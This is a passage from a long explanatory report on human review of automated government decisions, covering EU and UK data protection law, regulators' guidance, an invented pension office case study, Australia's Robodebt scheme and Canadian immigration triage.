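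The SCHUFA ruling alarmed Dutch officials, whose tax authority uses automated tools to select tax returns and benefit applications for checks. In April 2024 the finance ministry asked the national data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), how Article 22 applied to these tools. The regulator replied that October in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). In August 2025, twenty months after the ruling, the tax authority still had to work out which of its selections were decisions, and the regulator urgently asked it for a plan to test its tools against the article (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025)).

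### The British test since February 2026

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision is now solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", which puts the regulators' earlier interpretation into statute. Anyone applying the test must also consider how far the decision relies on profiling (the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour). The separate rules for law enforcement bodies, in the Data Protection Act's provisions on *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), use the same wording but cover only decisions with adverse effects.

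Failing the test now has milder consequences. According to Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the Act moved the UK from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. The new system applies to decisions from 5 February 2026. An agency may now make most solely automated decisions if it tells people about them and lets them comment, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data such as health records, so a token review is a more serious legal problem in disability benefits than in an ordinary pension recalculation.

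The ICO explained how it reads the new test in draft guidance of 31 March 2026, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). For human involvement to be meaningful, a person should:

1. assess and review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
2. have the ability to influence the outcome;
3. have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
4. have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
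5. take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects reviewers to apply these criteria every time they make a decision about a person. Spot checks are insufficient because unchecked decisions have no meaningful human involvement. The review also has to come before the decision takes effect. Designing the software or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement. The organisation should keep a record of how the reviewer was involved.

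One of the ICO's examples sets a fairly modest standard. An automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the attendance data and issues a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement, although the manager looked only at data the system collected. In the EU guidelines' example, the reviewer also considers "other factors". An officer who checks a pension calculation against the earnings record would resemble the HR manager, but one who reads only the finished calculation would not.

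The ICO's guidance was not final by mid-November 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the final version would follow in the summer. The ICO's *Technology* page later gave winter 2026, and its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on advertising from 13 November, still described the guidance as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice is due to follow, probably in 2027, and will carry more weight than the guidance because courts will have to take it into account. Under Article 22D, ministers can also make regulations that define when human involvement is or isn't meaningful, so a government could approve a type of review that the ICO considers inadequate.

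### What regulators expect about time and workload

The ICO's five criteria do not mention time, though officials need enough of it to take the relevant data into account. The Spanish regulator, AEPD, treats time as a separate condition. It gives the example of an official who must every day oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages each. The official would have to read and analyse 21 pages a minute, so human supervision would be impossible in practice, however competent the official was.

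The Dutch regulator published its final guidance in July 2025. It offers organisations examples and questions to work through, covering people, technology, design, process and governance (Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making*, 2025). According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, reviewers must consider all relevant factors, not only the data the algorithm used. When the regulator opened the consultation that March, it warned that time constraints or an unclear system could affect the outcome of a decision (PONT Data&Privacy's *Consultatie betekenisvolle menselijke tussenkomst bij algoritmische besluitvorming*).

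The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, gives more detailed advice in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It recommends giving reviewers enough time for the kind of decision they face, since confirming that a photograph shows someone driving is quicker than judging whether the driver broke the law. It also proposes that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system operates on its own. That would put the burden on the agency to show otherwise, much as the Amsterdam court did. But the EDPS offers this as good practice and expressly not as an interpretation of the law.

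The EDPS's May 2026 *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* turns the advice into items an institution can tick. Under the checklist, reviewers should have realistic timeframes, a maximum workload for each shift and no other tasks while they review. It also includes planting errors, measuring how many errors reviewers detect, and giving reviewers breaks after demanding decisions.

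Each officer in the invented pension office now signs 60 recalculations a day, assuming 20 working days a month. At 25 minutes each, a realistic limit would be 12. The EDPS checklist also calls for more than one person to independently check decisions with legal effects, which include every pension recalculation. Two 25-minute reviews of each case would require 100 officers instead of ten. The EDPS did not design the checklist as a formal test of compliance, and few agencies could afford the staff to treat it as one. However, a limit on cases per shift is easy for an outsider to verify, unlike most of the ICO's criteria.

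### The AI Act and the Digital Omnibus

Article 22 applies to decisions, and the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also regulates the systems behind them. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits or to help examine asylum, visa and residence applications. Its Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override an output and stop the system. An agency that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

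An agency cannot avoid these duties just by adding a reviewer, because the Act covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. One exemption seems to fit machine-prepared decisions. It covers systems that only perform a preparatory task and pose no significant risk, unless they profile people. The Act does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, so an ordinary pension calculator is probably outside it.

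The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these high-risk duties, and gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, called the Digital Omnibus, that would postpone the start date to December 2027 at the latest. An agency should check the amended text before relying on the 2026 date.

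The same package proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR, which regulators read as prohibiting solely automated decisions whether or not anyone objects. The proposal would have replaced the "right not to be subject" to these decisions with a list of the circumstances that permit them. According to Rijo, the Commission was trying to change the regulators' reading, but Rijo's October 2026 account still sets out Article 22 with its original wording and exceptions. The change would probably make little difference to most benefits agencies, since they would need a law authorising solely automated decisions either way.

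### Canada and Australia

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making links human involvement to the seriousness of the decision. In the 2021 version, decisions with a high or very high impact require specific points of human intervention, and "the final decision must be made by a human." The directive covers technology that assists officials as well as technology that replaces them, so an agency cannot avoid it by arguing that a human was involved. Its weakness is that it specifies who must make the final decision but not how, so an officer who approves a summary without opening the file could appear to comply.

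In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Australia's Full Federal Court held by two to one that a decision requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion as well as an outward expression of it. A taxpayer with a large debt had received a letter from the tax office that appeared to waive the interest if he paid about A$839,000 by a certain date. He paid, but the tax office then said that it had never decided to waive the interest. An official had entered details into a template system that generated the letter, and had not read the letter before it went out. The majority agreed with the tax office that there was no decision, because the letter was not accompanied by the required mental process.

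The third judge, Duncan Kerr, dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with technology, because agencies increasingly produce outcomes without any human mental process. On this view, it would be unfair for an agency to send someone a clear letter and later disown it.

In this case, requiring a mental process hurt the person who had relied on the letter, even though the requirement seems to protect people against rubber-stamping. The majority's reasoning could also create a problem for someone who receives a refusal that no official has read. If nobody made a decision, the refusal may have no legal force, but the claimant may also have nothing to appeal. European data protection law avoids this difficulty by treating the automated result as a decision and giving the person rights against it.

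### A five-minute review against the UK criteria

Before applying the ICO's criteria to the invented pension office, a lawyer would ask whether the software makes decisions at all. In the ICO's view, a system does not make its own decision if it only applies a simple rule that a person set in advance, such as a shop accepting some payment cards and rejecting others. Software that multiplies years of contributions by a fixed rate looks similar. But if it estimates missing earnings or chooses between two conflicting records, it is evaluating personal information. Suppose the pension software does this.

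As before, officers have five minutes for a review that needs 25, open the earnings record in 30% of cases and catch 20% of errors.

| ICO criterion | Evidence in the invented office | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Review at a point where it can affect the outcome | Officers sign before the new pension takes effect, but have a fifth of the time they need | Right moment, doubtful review |
| Ability to influence the outcome | The screen lets officers reject a recalculation, and they reject 96 a month | Met |
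| Discretion and authority to alter the decision | The rules allow corrections without a manager's approval | Met, unless managers discourage them |
| Training and qualifications | Officers know pension law but have no training in how the software estimates earnings | Partly met |
| Account taken of the relevant data | Officers do not open the earnings record in 70% of cases | Not met in those cases |

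The criteria about powers are the easiest to meet and document, because an office can write those powers into a job description. The short review fails the last criterion because in 8,400 of the 12,000 cases a month the officer signs without seeing the main evidence. Under the ICO's approach each decision is assessed separately, so those 8,400 are probably solely automated, although the pensioners receive the same letter as those in the other 3,600 cases. Some of the 3,600 may also be solely automated, if officers open the record but lack the time to use it.

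A defender of the office could argue that the ICO's list is only draft guidance, that Parliament required "meaningful" involvement rather than a complete recalculation, and that the officers do correct 96 errors a month. The last argument has some force. In its 2025 report, the EDPS defined meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions, and by that standard a reviewer who catches one error in five is better than none. The American bail judges whose overrides mostly made decisions worse would fail the EDPS's definition, although they had the information and authority that the ICO looks for. A reviewer can therefore pass a legal test based on the conditions of review but fail one based on its results, or the reverse.

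Compared with the five-minute reviews, the office caught about twice as many errors when a model picked 3,000 recalculations for a longer review and officers signed the other 9,000 unread. But those 9,000 decisions would clearly be solely automated, whereas a manager could at least try to defend the five-minute reviews. The ban on spot checks might therefore lead an office that cared only about its legal position to choose the five-minute reviews, even though they miss more errors.

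The ICO's position is still reasonable, because a pensioner in the unread batch gets no human consideration, however well the average pensioner does. British law now also lets the office keep the better arrangement honestly, by accepting that the 9,000 decisions are solely automated, telling those pensioners so and offering them a human review on request. The office would need a further legal basis if a calculation used health data, such as for someone who retired through illness.

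### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

All these tests assume that a reviewer who meets the conditions will do some good. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world and argued that this assumption is largely untested. Twenty of them, including the GDPR, restrict or attach conditions to "solely" automated decisions. Another 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". Few refer to evidence on whether people can do what the policy expects of them, and those that do mostly express doubts.

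Green criticises all three approaches. Rules about solely automated decisions miss most controversial government systems, where a person already makes the final decision. Giving officials discretion does little good, because most research suggests that people are bad at judging which outputs to override. Police in London, for example, judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Requiring "meaningful" oversight does not solve the problem either, because the policies he surveyed did not define it and its usual components are hard to achieve or do not reliably improve decisions. A right to request human review afterwards puts the work on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom will not know they can ask.

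He also concludes that if reviewers cannot do the job, requiring them makes faulty tools look safe and lets agencies and vendors shift the blame to front-line staff. Courts in Indiana and Wisconsin accepted the use of risk scores in criminal sentencing on the grounds that judges had discretion over how to use them. Allegheny County defended its child welfare tool partly by pointing to its workers' willingness to use their own judgement.

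The Los Angeles and bail studies support much of this, but Green acknowledges that Allegheny County's staff departed more often from faulty scores. The official defence was therefore partly true in that county. Many of his other examples come from policing and criminal justice, where officials predict behaviour or identify faces, so they are a weaker guide to pension calculations. The survey also leans towards contested American tools, since ten of its 41 documents concern criminal justice risk assessments or the Allegheny County system.

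The claim about legitimacy is harder to test. Green's examples show that courts and agencies use human discretion to justify a tool, but not that they would have given up the tool without that argument. Some might have used it with no reviewer. The later guidance does respond to the criticism. The ICO has listed what "meaningful" requires, and the EDPS warns in its checklist that a system needing frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not go into production. Neither provides the evidence Green asked for, that the reviewers in a particular office improve its decisions.

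### The incentive to add a nominal reviewer

Green also notes that rules about "solely" automated decisions may encourage agencies to add superficial reviewers. If any human involvement takes a decision outside the rules, agencies have a reason to choose the cheapest kind. Wagner made the same point about quasi-automation. In the invented pension office, signing 12,000 recalculations a month at five seconds each takes 1,000 minutes and costs about 830, while reviewing them properly takes 300,000 minutes and costs 250,000.

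The stricter tests address this directly and, on paper, prevent it. Under the 2018 guidelines, the Amsterdam ruling and the new British statute, a decision signed off in five seconds is still solely automated, so the agency pays 830 and gains no exemption. SCHUFA makes this tactic harder still, because the score may count as the decision before the nominal reviewer sees it.

In Britain, agencies also have less to gain than before from claiming that officials make the decisions. An agency that admits its decisions are solely automated can usually go on making them if it provides the safeguards. These cost money, because some people will ask for a human review, but much less than reviewing every case. The incentive to claim human involvement is still strongest where the law restricts automated decisions most, as with sensitive data. For example, a disability benefits agency that could not meet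 the extra conditions for automated use of health records would have a strong reason to claim that its officials make the decisions.

Some organisations also fail the test without meaning to. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, the ICO spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it. These employers were not government agencies, but an official who believes that a person always decides could easily make the same mistake.

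### Whether regulators can check

A strict test deters token reviews only if someone is likely to notice them. The largest penalty so far under Article 22 suggests that regulators can act, but slowly. In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts and telling drivers too little about it. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has appealed.

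This was also one of the easier kinds of case to prove, because the regulator found that the decisions were fully automated. Biçer (2026) reports in *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions* that Uber now replies that people are involved in such decisions. To test that reply, a regulator would need more than a description of the process. It would have to find out what those people look at, how long they take and how often they correct a mistake.

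The ICO has gained some of the powers it would need to find token reviews. Mondaq's *What The ICO's Transformation Into The Information Commission Means For Your Organisation* (2026) explains that it can now compel witnesses to attend interviews and require an organisation to provide a report from an approved expert. Interviewing ten pension officers separately about their last working day would probably reveal more than any policy document. But the ICO says it will use these powers for the most serious cases. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that in June 2026 critics threatened the ICO with legal action for allegedly ignoring thousands of complaints. Complaints are a poor way to find token reviews in any case, because a claimant sees a signed letter and cannot know how long the official spent on it.

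Regulators can therefore investigate a suspect office thoroughly but cannot watch ordinary offices all the time. Routine checks depend on the records that agencies keep, and the ICO's draft requires too little. The record it requires, of how the person was involved, could be a line that the software adds to every file, like the ready-made "I have decided" in the Home Office's tagging reviews. Without a real review, it would be much harder to produce records of the time each officer spent, the documents they opened and the results of planted-error tests. With those records, an inspector could see within minutes that officers at the pension office had signed 8,400 recalculations in a month without opening the earnings record.

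## Tracing who answers for a wrong decision

Suppose an inspector finds those 8,400 unopened earnings records, and one belongs to a retired bus driver who loses 50 a month because the software left out a year of contributions. She will want her money, and she may also want to know who let this happen. Liability to repair is the duty to put a decision right by paying what is missing, cancelling a debt or reopening an application. It normally falls on the agency, whoever was at fault, and the agency can meet it in full without anyone explaining the mistake. Personal answerability is a particular person's duty to explain their part in a mistake and face a consequence if they did their job badly.

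An accountability gap exists when an agency has made a wrong decision and nobody who could have prevented it can be called to account. One view is that such gaps are common because responsibility is spread across many people. The officer relied on the software, the designer followed the specification, the agency head trusted the managers and the minister trusted the agency head. Each has a reasonable excuse, and together the excuses leave nobody answerable for the mistake. The opposing view is that the agency is always liable for its decisions, so if a claimant never gets the money she is owed, courts and regulators have failed to enforce that liability. The first view is mostly about who can be called to account and the second mostly about whether the harm is put right, so they could both be right about the same case.

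### Five people who could have prevented the error

An investigator can check for a gap by asking what each person knew, what they could change and what sanctions they could face. In the invented pension office, the answers might look like this.

| Person | What they know | What they can change | What can happen to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer who signed | That five minutes is too short, but not which cases are wrong | One decision, if they spot the error | Reprimand, poor appraisal, dismissal |
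| Manager who set the workload | The minutes available per case | Targets, and which cases get a longer review | Poor appraisal, demotion |
| Software designer or vendor | How the software estimates missing earnings | The rule behind every case | Contract penalties, if the agency can prove a breach |
| Agency head | The backlog, the budget and the savings | Staff numbers, and whether anyone measures errors | Disciplinary action, usually only while in public employment |
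| Minister | What the agency head's summaries contain | The law, the budget and whether the scheme continues | Questions in parliament, loss of office |

The officer is the easiest of the five to identify and has the least power over the error rate. The designer can correct every case that a faulty rule affects, but the bus driver has no contract with the software company and would probably struggle to sue it. The agency does have a contract, but if it left conflicting records out of the specification, the company may have delivered exactly what the agency ordered.

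The managers and the agency head didn't know that officers were missing 384 errors a month, because nobody had measured it. But they could have found out by having 400 cases decided again, which would have taken a sixth of the officers' time for one month. It is therefore fairer to judge people by what they could have found out with reasonable effort than by what they knew. An officer who had only 5 of the 25 minutes needed for a proper review has a good excuse for missing an error, while an agency head who never asked for the catch rate has a much weaker excuse for not knowing it.

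### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they barely control fails. In her account, blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. In both cases, public attention focused on the operators' errors, although the design of the controls or the automation had contributed to them.

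A pension officer with five minutes per case fits this description well. The office can tell the bus driver that a trained person checked her pension, which is formally true and directs her attention to the officer. Wagner observes that organisations sometimes do this deliberately, putting a person in place to carry the legal blame.

The concept has limits when applied to benefits offices. It describes who gets blamed but doesn't prove that the operator was innocent, since an officer who had enough time to check a decision and didn't would also prefer to blame the system. Investigators examine a pilot's actions after a plane crash, but usually nobody investigates a wrong pension decision, so in ordinary benefits work it may be more likely that no individual is blamed.

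### Robodebt: debts from averaged income

The fullest public record of who knew what about automated benefit decisions comes from Robodebt, an Australian debt scheme that began with pilots in 2015. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, heard 115 witnesses and published its findings in July 2023. Robodebt serves here only as a comparison, because it removed the reviewers, whereas in rubber-stamping they remain but have too little to do.

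The scheme compared the income people had reported while on benefits with what their employers had reported to the tax office. Australian benefits depend on income in each fortnight, but employers often gave only a yearly total. If the person didn't explain a discrepancy, or just confirmed the employer's figure, the system divided the total evenly across the fortnights in the employer's stated period, often the whole year.

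In an invented example, a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Her yearly income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system treats her as having failed to report A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, she appears to have been overpaid A$450 each time, or A$5,850 in all. A 10% penalty, which the real scheme could also add, brings the demand to A$6,435, although she owes nothing. Averaging would have given the right answer only if she had earned the same amount every fortnight.

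Before Robodebt, officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious discrepancies a year, according to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). They read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, required the employer to give exact dates and amounts. The new scheme was to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, which would have taken 43 years at the old rate. The government expected gross savings of A$1.1 billion, which depended on keeping officers out of the process. Staff left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online.

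This made recipients the main check on the software. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of them made contact. If people with wrong debts responded at the same rate, they could have stopped at most 40% of the errors before the department demanded money, even if they had all kept old payslips and understood the website. By late January 2017, the system had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had covered.

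IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Royal Commission's conclusion that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. That is fair if the human element means the old reviews, in which officers collected the evidence that averaging replaced. An officer who signed each averaged debt after a few seconds would have added a name to the demand without making it more accurate.

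### What the people behind Robodebt knew

No front-line official signed the debts, but Moynihan reports in *Robodebt* that compliance officers close to the cases warned in early 2016, verbally and in writing, that the scheme was flawed. Agency leaders dismissed the criticism, and the officers had no power to act on what they knew. The leaders, who did have that power, measured success by gross savings, which included wrong debts that people had paid.

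Two departments shared responsibility above them. The Department of Human Services (DHS) ran the scheme, and the Department of Social Services (DSS) handled benefits law and policy. In late 2014, DSS's lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) investigated six people referred by the Royal Commission. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, misled DSS officials in February 2015 by telling them that the revised proposal wouldn't involve averaging, although he knew that it would.

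Two officials who worked on the scheme's design made a more innocent mistake. DHS officers had occasionally used averaging as a last resort after looking for better evidence, and the two believed the automated version was the same in principle. Both inquiries accepted they were sincere. The National Anti-Corruption Commission attributed Withnell's misconduct partly to their branch's "profound ignorance" of social security law and its failure to involve the department's lawyers properly. The two officials could have changed the method, and although they didn't know it was unlawful, they could have found out by asking.

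The consultancy PwC also learned a good deal about the scheme, which DHS hired it to help fix in 2017. PwC had nearly finished a critical report when the department decided it didn't need to receive it, but DHS still paid the rest of the fee. A contractor in this position answers to its client, so the client can withhold the contractor's findings about a failing system from the public for as long as it wants.

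Outside scrutiny failed as well. According to the anti-corruption investigation, Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office about the legal advice during its 2017 investigation. The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the system followed the law, and ministers cited the report against critics for the next two years. In August 2018 outside lawyers sent DSS a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, but nobody finalised it or acted on it. The government stopped raising debts on averages alone in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General advised against the practice.

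### Whether the minister should have asked

Scott Morrison, the minister for social services in early 2015 and later prime minister, is the hardest case. In February 2015 he approved further work on the proposal based on a brief warning that the law would have to change. The version that went to a Cabinet committee the next month stated that no legislation was necessary and didn't mention averaging. The Royal Commission concluded that he allowed Cabinet to be misled by not asking why the advice had reversed.

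The National Anti-Corruption Commission disagreed and cleared Morrison of corrupt conduct. The proposal was one of 51 from his portfolio in that budget. Committee members met for four to six hours at a time over several weeks. They worked mainly from Department of Finance summaries and usually gave the attached documents little attention. Ministers treated the signature of a department's top official as a guarantee that the details were right. The commission also thought that if Morrison had asked, DSS would probably have said it now understood the proposal better, and that he would hardly have been at fault for accepting this.

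Much of this account of how Cabinet worked comes from Morrison's own sworn evidence, although no witness contradicted it. The commission was also looking for dishonesty, so clearing him doesn't settle whether he did the job well. Under the convention of ministerial responsibility, he answered for his department's failures whether or not he was personally at fault. The Australian Government, by then led by a different party, took this position when its response to the Royal Commission said that former ministers bore "ultimate responsibility".

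Morrison approved his brief in much the same conditions as the pension officer, though no software prepared it. Both had too many cases, too little time and a summary in place of the evidence. If those conditions excuse the minister, they should also excuse the officer, arguably more so, because an officer with a daily target can't change the timetable, while Cabinet can change its own, even if one minister can't do so alone.

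### Consequences up to 2026

The government eventually met its liability to repair. In May 2020 it announced refunds, which came to A$746 million for some 381,000 people, or just under A$2,000 each on average. It also cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion and settled a class action that November. This supports the view that the agency is always liable, but the repair came more than three years after newspapers had widely reported wrong debts. By then some people had borrowed money or sold their cars to pay, and families had linked suicides to the debt notices, none of which a refund can undo.

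Personal consequences were much lighter. A public service inquiry found that 12 people had broken the code of conduct 97 times, according to ACOSS, the national body for community welfare organisations. Two former agency heads, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, accounted for 25 of those breaches. Both had left the public service, so the commissioner could not sanction them and could only require them to disclose the findings if they sought government work again. The broadcaster SBS reported that four people still in the service received penalties such as fines, reprimands and demotions, which leaves eight of the 12 without a penalty. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Robodebt Code of Conduct process* explains that those who resigned or retired before or during the inquiries were not sanctioned.

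Whether someone was sanctioned therefore depended less on what they had done than on whether they still had the job. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had recommended changing the law so that the authorities could investigate former agency heads and make disciplinary declarations against former staff.

The anti-corruption investigation ended in March 2026 with findings of serious corrupt conduct against Withnell and Wilson, both retired, and none against the other four, who included Campbell and Morrison. The National Anti-Corruption Commission referred nobody to prosecutors because key admissions made during the investigation are not admissible in criminal proceedings, according to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*. An inquiry that can compel people to answer questions may get a fuller explanation but weaken the case for punishment. The commission also pointed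 out in 2024, when it first declined to investigate, that it could not "grant a remedy or impose a sanction", according to IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*.

Robodebt led to some accountability, because the Royal Commission made ministers and senior officials explain themselves in public, which most wrong decisions never lead to. But an explanation eight years after the scheme was designed, followed by penalties for four people, is a weak deterrent to the next agency head who wants quick savings. Holding officials accountable is difficult partly because it is hard to prove what they knew, and rules that punish only those who knew give officials a reason not to ask. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved the class action settlement, wrote that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but that proving they actually knew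 the scheme was unlawful was "quite another thing".

Harsher personal penalties could backfire, though, because officials who expect punishment for admitting a mistake have a reason to hide it. The anti-corruption investigation described one senior DHS official as obsessively worried about criticism of her role, and found that she had tried more than once to bend the results of PwC's review. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms since Robodebt protect individual rights better but do little about the more powerful structural causes of such harm.

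### Canada: officers who make every refusal

A spokesperson for Canada's immigration minister told reporters that AI "plays no role in decision-making on immigration applications" and that trained officers make every refusal after a full human review (Global News, 2026). The first claim is hard to reconcile with the immigration department's (IRCC's) use of visa triage models that automatically approve the eligibility part of some applications.

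This is hard for applicants to test. Immigration lawyer Yameena Ansari says in Jagannathan's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* that there is no formal way to challenge a triage classification, and that the records applicants can obtain don't plainly state whether triage played a part. Another lawyer, Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, has seen wording from risk indicators in officers' notes only a handful of times in thousands of cases. She also cites internal figures suggesting that officers spend under two minutes on each temporary residence application, which may be enough to approve a simple visit but is very little time for a refusal that depends on bank statements, family ties and travel history.

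University of Toronto researchers compared the department's own assessment of the triage system with thousands of Reddit posts by applicants. The department emphasised transparency and human oversight in its documents, while applicants tried to work out from one another's results what bank balance or travel history would satisfy an officer. The department rated the harm from delays as moderate and reversible at most, but applicants described disrupted weddings, pregnancies and job offers. People who post about a visa are more likely to have had trouble with one, so the posts cannot show how common these problems are.

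Chinook, the Excel-based tool that condenses applications for officers, is a simpler case of the same problem. If an officer refuses someone because a document didn't appear on the screen, the officer had too little information, the designer chose what the screen showed, and the manager set the pace of work. The department attributes the refusal to the officer alone.

The same is true of Kémy Adé, the scientist who was refused permanent residence in a decision, reported in March 2026, that cited job duties she had never had. The department began to repair the decision by reopening her file. But it denied that generative AI played a role, which makes the officer appear to have written the invented duties. A moral crumple zone could form this way, though nothing public shows that the officer faced any consequence or that anyone has explained where the text came from.

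Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada now sends applicants the deciding officer's notes with most refusals (*Explaining application refusals*, 2025). It began with temporary residence in July 2025 and added permanent residence in May 2026, three months after Adé's refusal. The notes give applicants something specific to dispute, but they don't reveal what the officer's screen displayed, and an officer can fill them with standard phrases.

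### A citation to a case that doesn't exist

In November 2026 a Canadian court ruling raised the suspicion that AI had invented part of a refugee decision. The Refugee Protection Division, which is part of an independent tribunal, not IRCC, had taken away a Hungarian man's refugee status in 2024 over a harassment conviction. Its decision quoted a Federal Court ruling that such harassment is a serious crime. Mach (2026) reports in *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status* that Justice Angus Grant could find no such ruling. He said it was "completely unclear" how the quotation came about and sent the case back.

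There is no evidence that AI was involved in *Horvath v. Canada*. Nobody raised the question in court, and the man's own lawyer, Peter Ivanyi, doesn't believe the tribunal member used it. He thinks the member carelessly misread a large amount of case law that the government had supplied. The tribunal directs its members not to use AI when writing decisions. A false quotation looks the same whether a language model invented it or a person misremembered it, so the case should not count as an AI error unless better evidence appears.

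The source of the mistake mattered less than usual for accountability, because the member had written the reasons under their own authority and a judge could look up the quotation in them. Cassandra Fultz, an immigration consultant quoted by Jagannathan, similarly thinks boilerplate refusals fail the legal standard for reasons whether a person or a machine produced them. An applicant can't challenge an error in a triage score in the same way, because they never see the score. The court could also only set the decision aside, two years after the tribunal had made it, and it didn't discipline anyone.

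### How many errors appeals correct

Agencies often respond to criticism of their reviewers by saying that people can appeal. In the invented pension office, officers miss 384 errors a month. If 10% of the people affected appeal and 80% of them win, appeals correct about 31 errors and leave 353 in place. Officers would catch 288 more errors if they had 25 minutes per case. For appeals to correct that many at the same success rate, about 94% of the people affected would have to appeal.

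Even an estimate of 31 corrected errors a month is probably too high, because overpaid pensioners have no reason to complain. If half the errors are overpayments, 192 pensioners are underpaid, and at the same rates appeals would correct about 15 errors a month. Many of the other underpaid pensioners will never learn of the error, because the letter contains a plausible figure and an official's signature.

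Winning an appeal may not get the error corrected either. In Canada, the Federal Court normally sends an unreasonable decision back for another officer to decide. The lawyer Andrew Koltun told Global News about an Afghan client whose second refusal copied the reasons from the first and repeated its error, and the client had to go back to court. CILA, an association of Canadian immigration lawyers, also wrote to IRCC in December 2025 about a growing trend of second refusals on identical grounds, and Justice Grant referred to the letter in *Kumar v. Canada* (2026). If the pension office sent its 31 successful appeals back through the same five-minute review without telling officers what was wrong, officers who catch 20% of errors would correct about six.

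Appeals are also a poor way to detect unfair patterns, because each concerns a single file and a refusal can look defensible until someone compares it with thousands of others. In 2022 a Canadian parliamentary committee examined why approval rates for study permits had fallen as low as 27% for French-speaking African applicants, and concluded that racial bias was a factor. No applicant could have established that from their own refusal letter. Nobody has yet done a comparable independent review of whether visa triage produces uneven results.

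### The rise in Canadian court cases

The number of people seeking a correction can overwhelm the courts. Canada's Federal Court received about 6,400 immigration cases in 2020, in line with the previous decade, and 9,700 in 2021. In 2025 it received more than 28,000, which was 86% of all its cases that year. It received more than 6,600 in the first quarter of 2026, so the numbers may have stopped rising, but they remain very high. The court has 44 judges, or one for about every 640 new immigration cases a year. Koltun's Afghan client got a hearing for his first case within a year, but his second still had no hearing date after a year and a half.

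Immigration lawyers blame the rise in litigation partly on automation. Jacqueline Bonisteel told Global News that refusals used to show some engagement with the evidence but now consist of "canned lines", because officers spend less time on each file. IRCC replies that no single factor explains the increase. It has processed record numbers of applications while the government has cut the number of places, and it says more decisions and refusals lead to more litigation. Bonisteel accepts that this could explain part of the rise. Paul Crampton, the court's former chief justice, also pointed to growing demand to come to Canada and a shortage of resources at the court.

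The timing doesn't clearly support either side. IRCC extended visa triage from China and India to all other countries in January 2022, but filings had already risen by about half in 2021, so the extension can't explain the first jump. Chinook could have contributed, since officers had used it since 2018, though filings stayed flat for the first two years.

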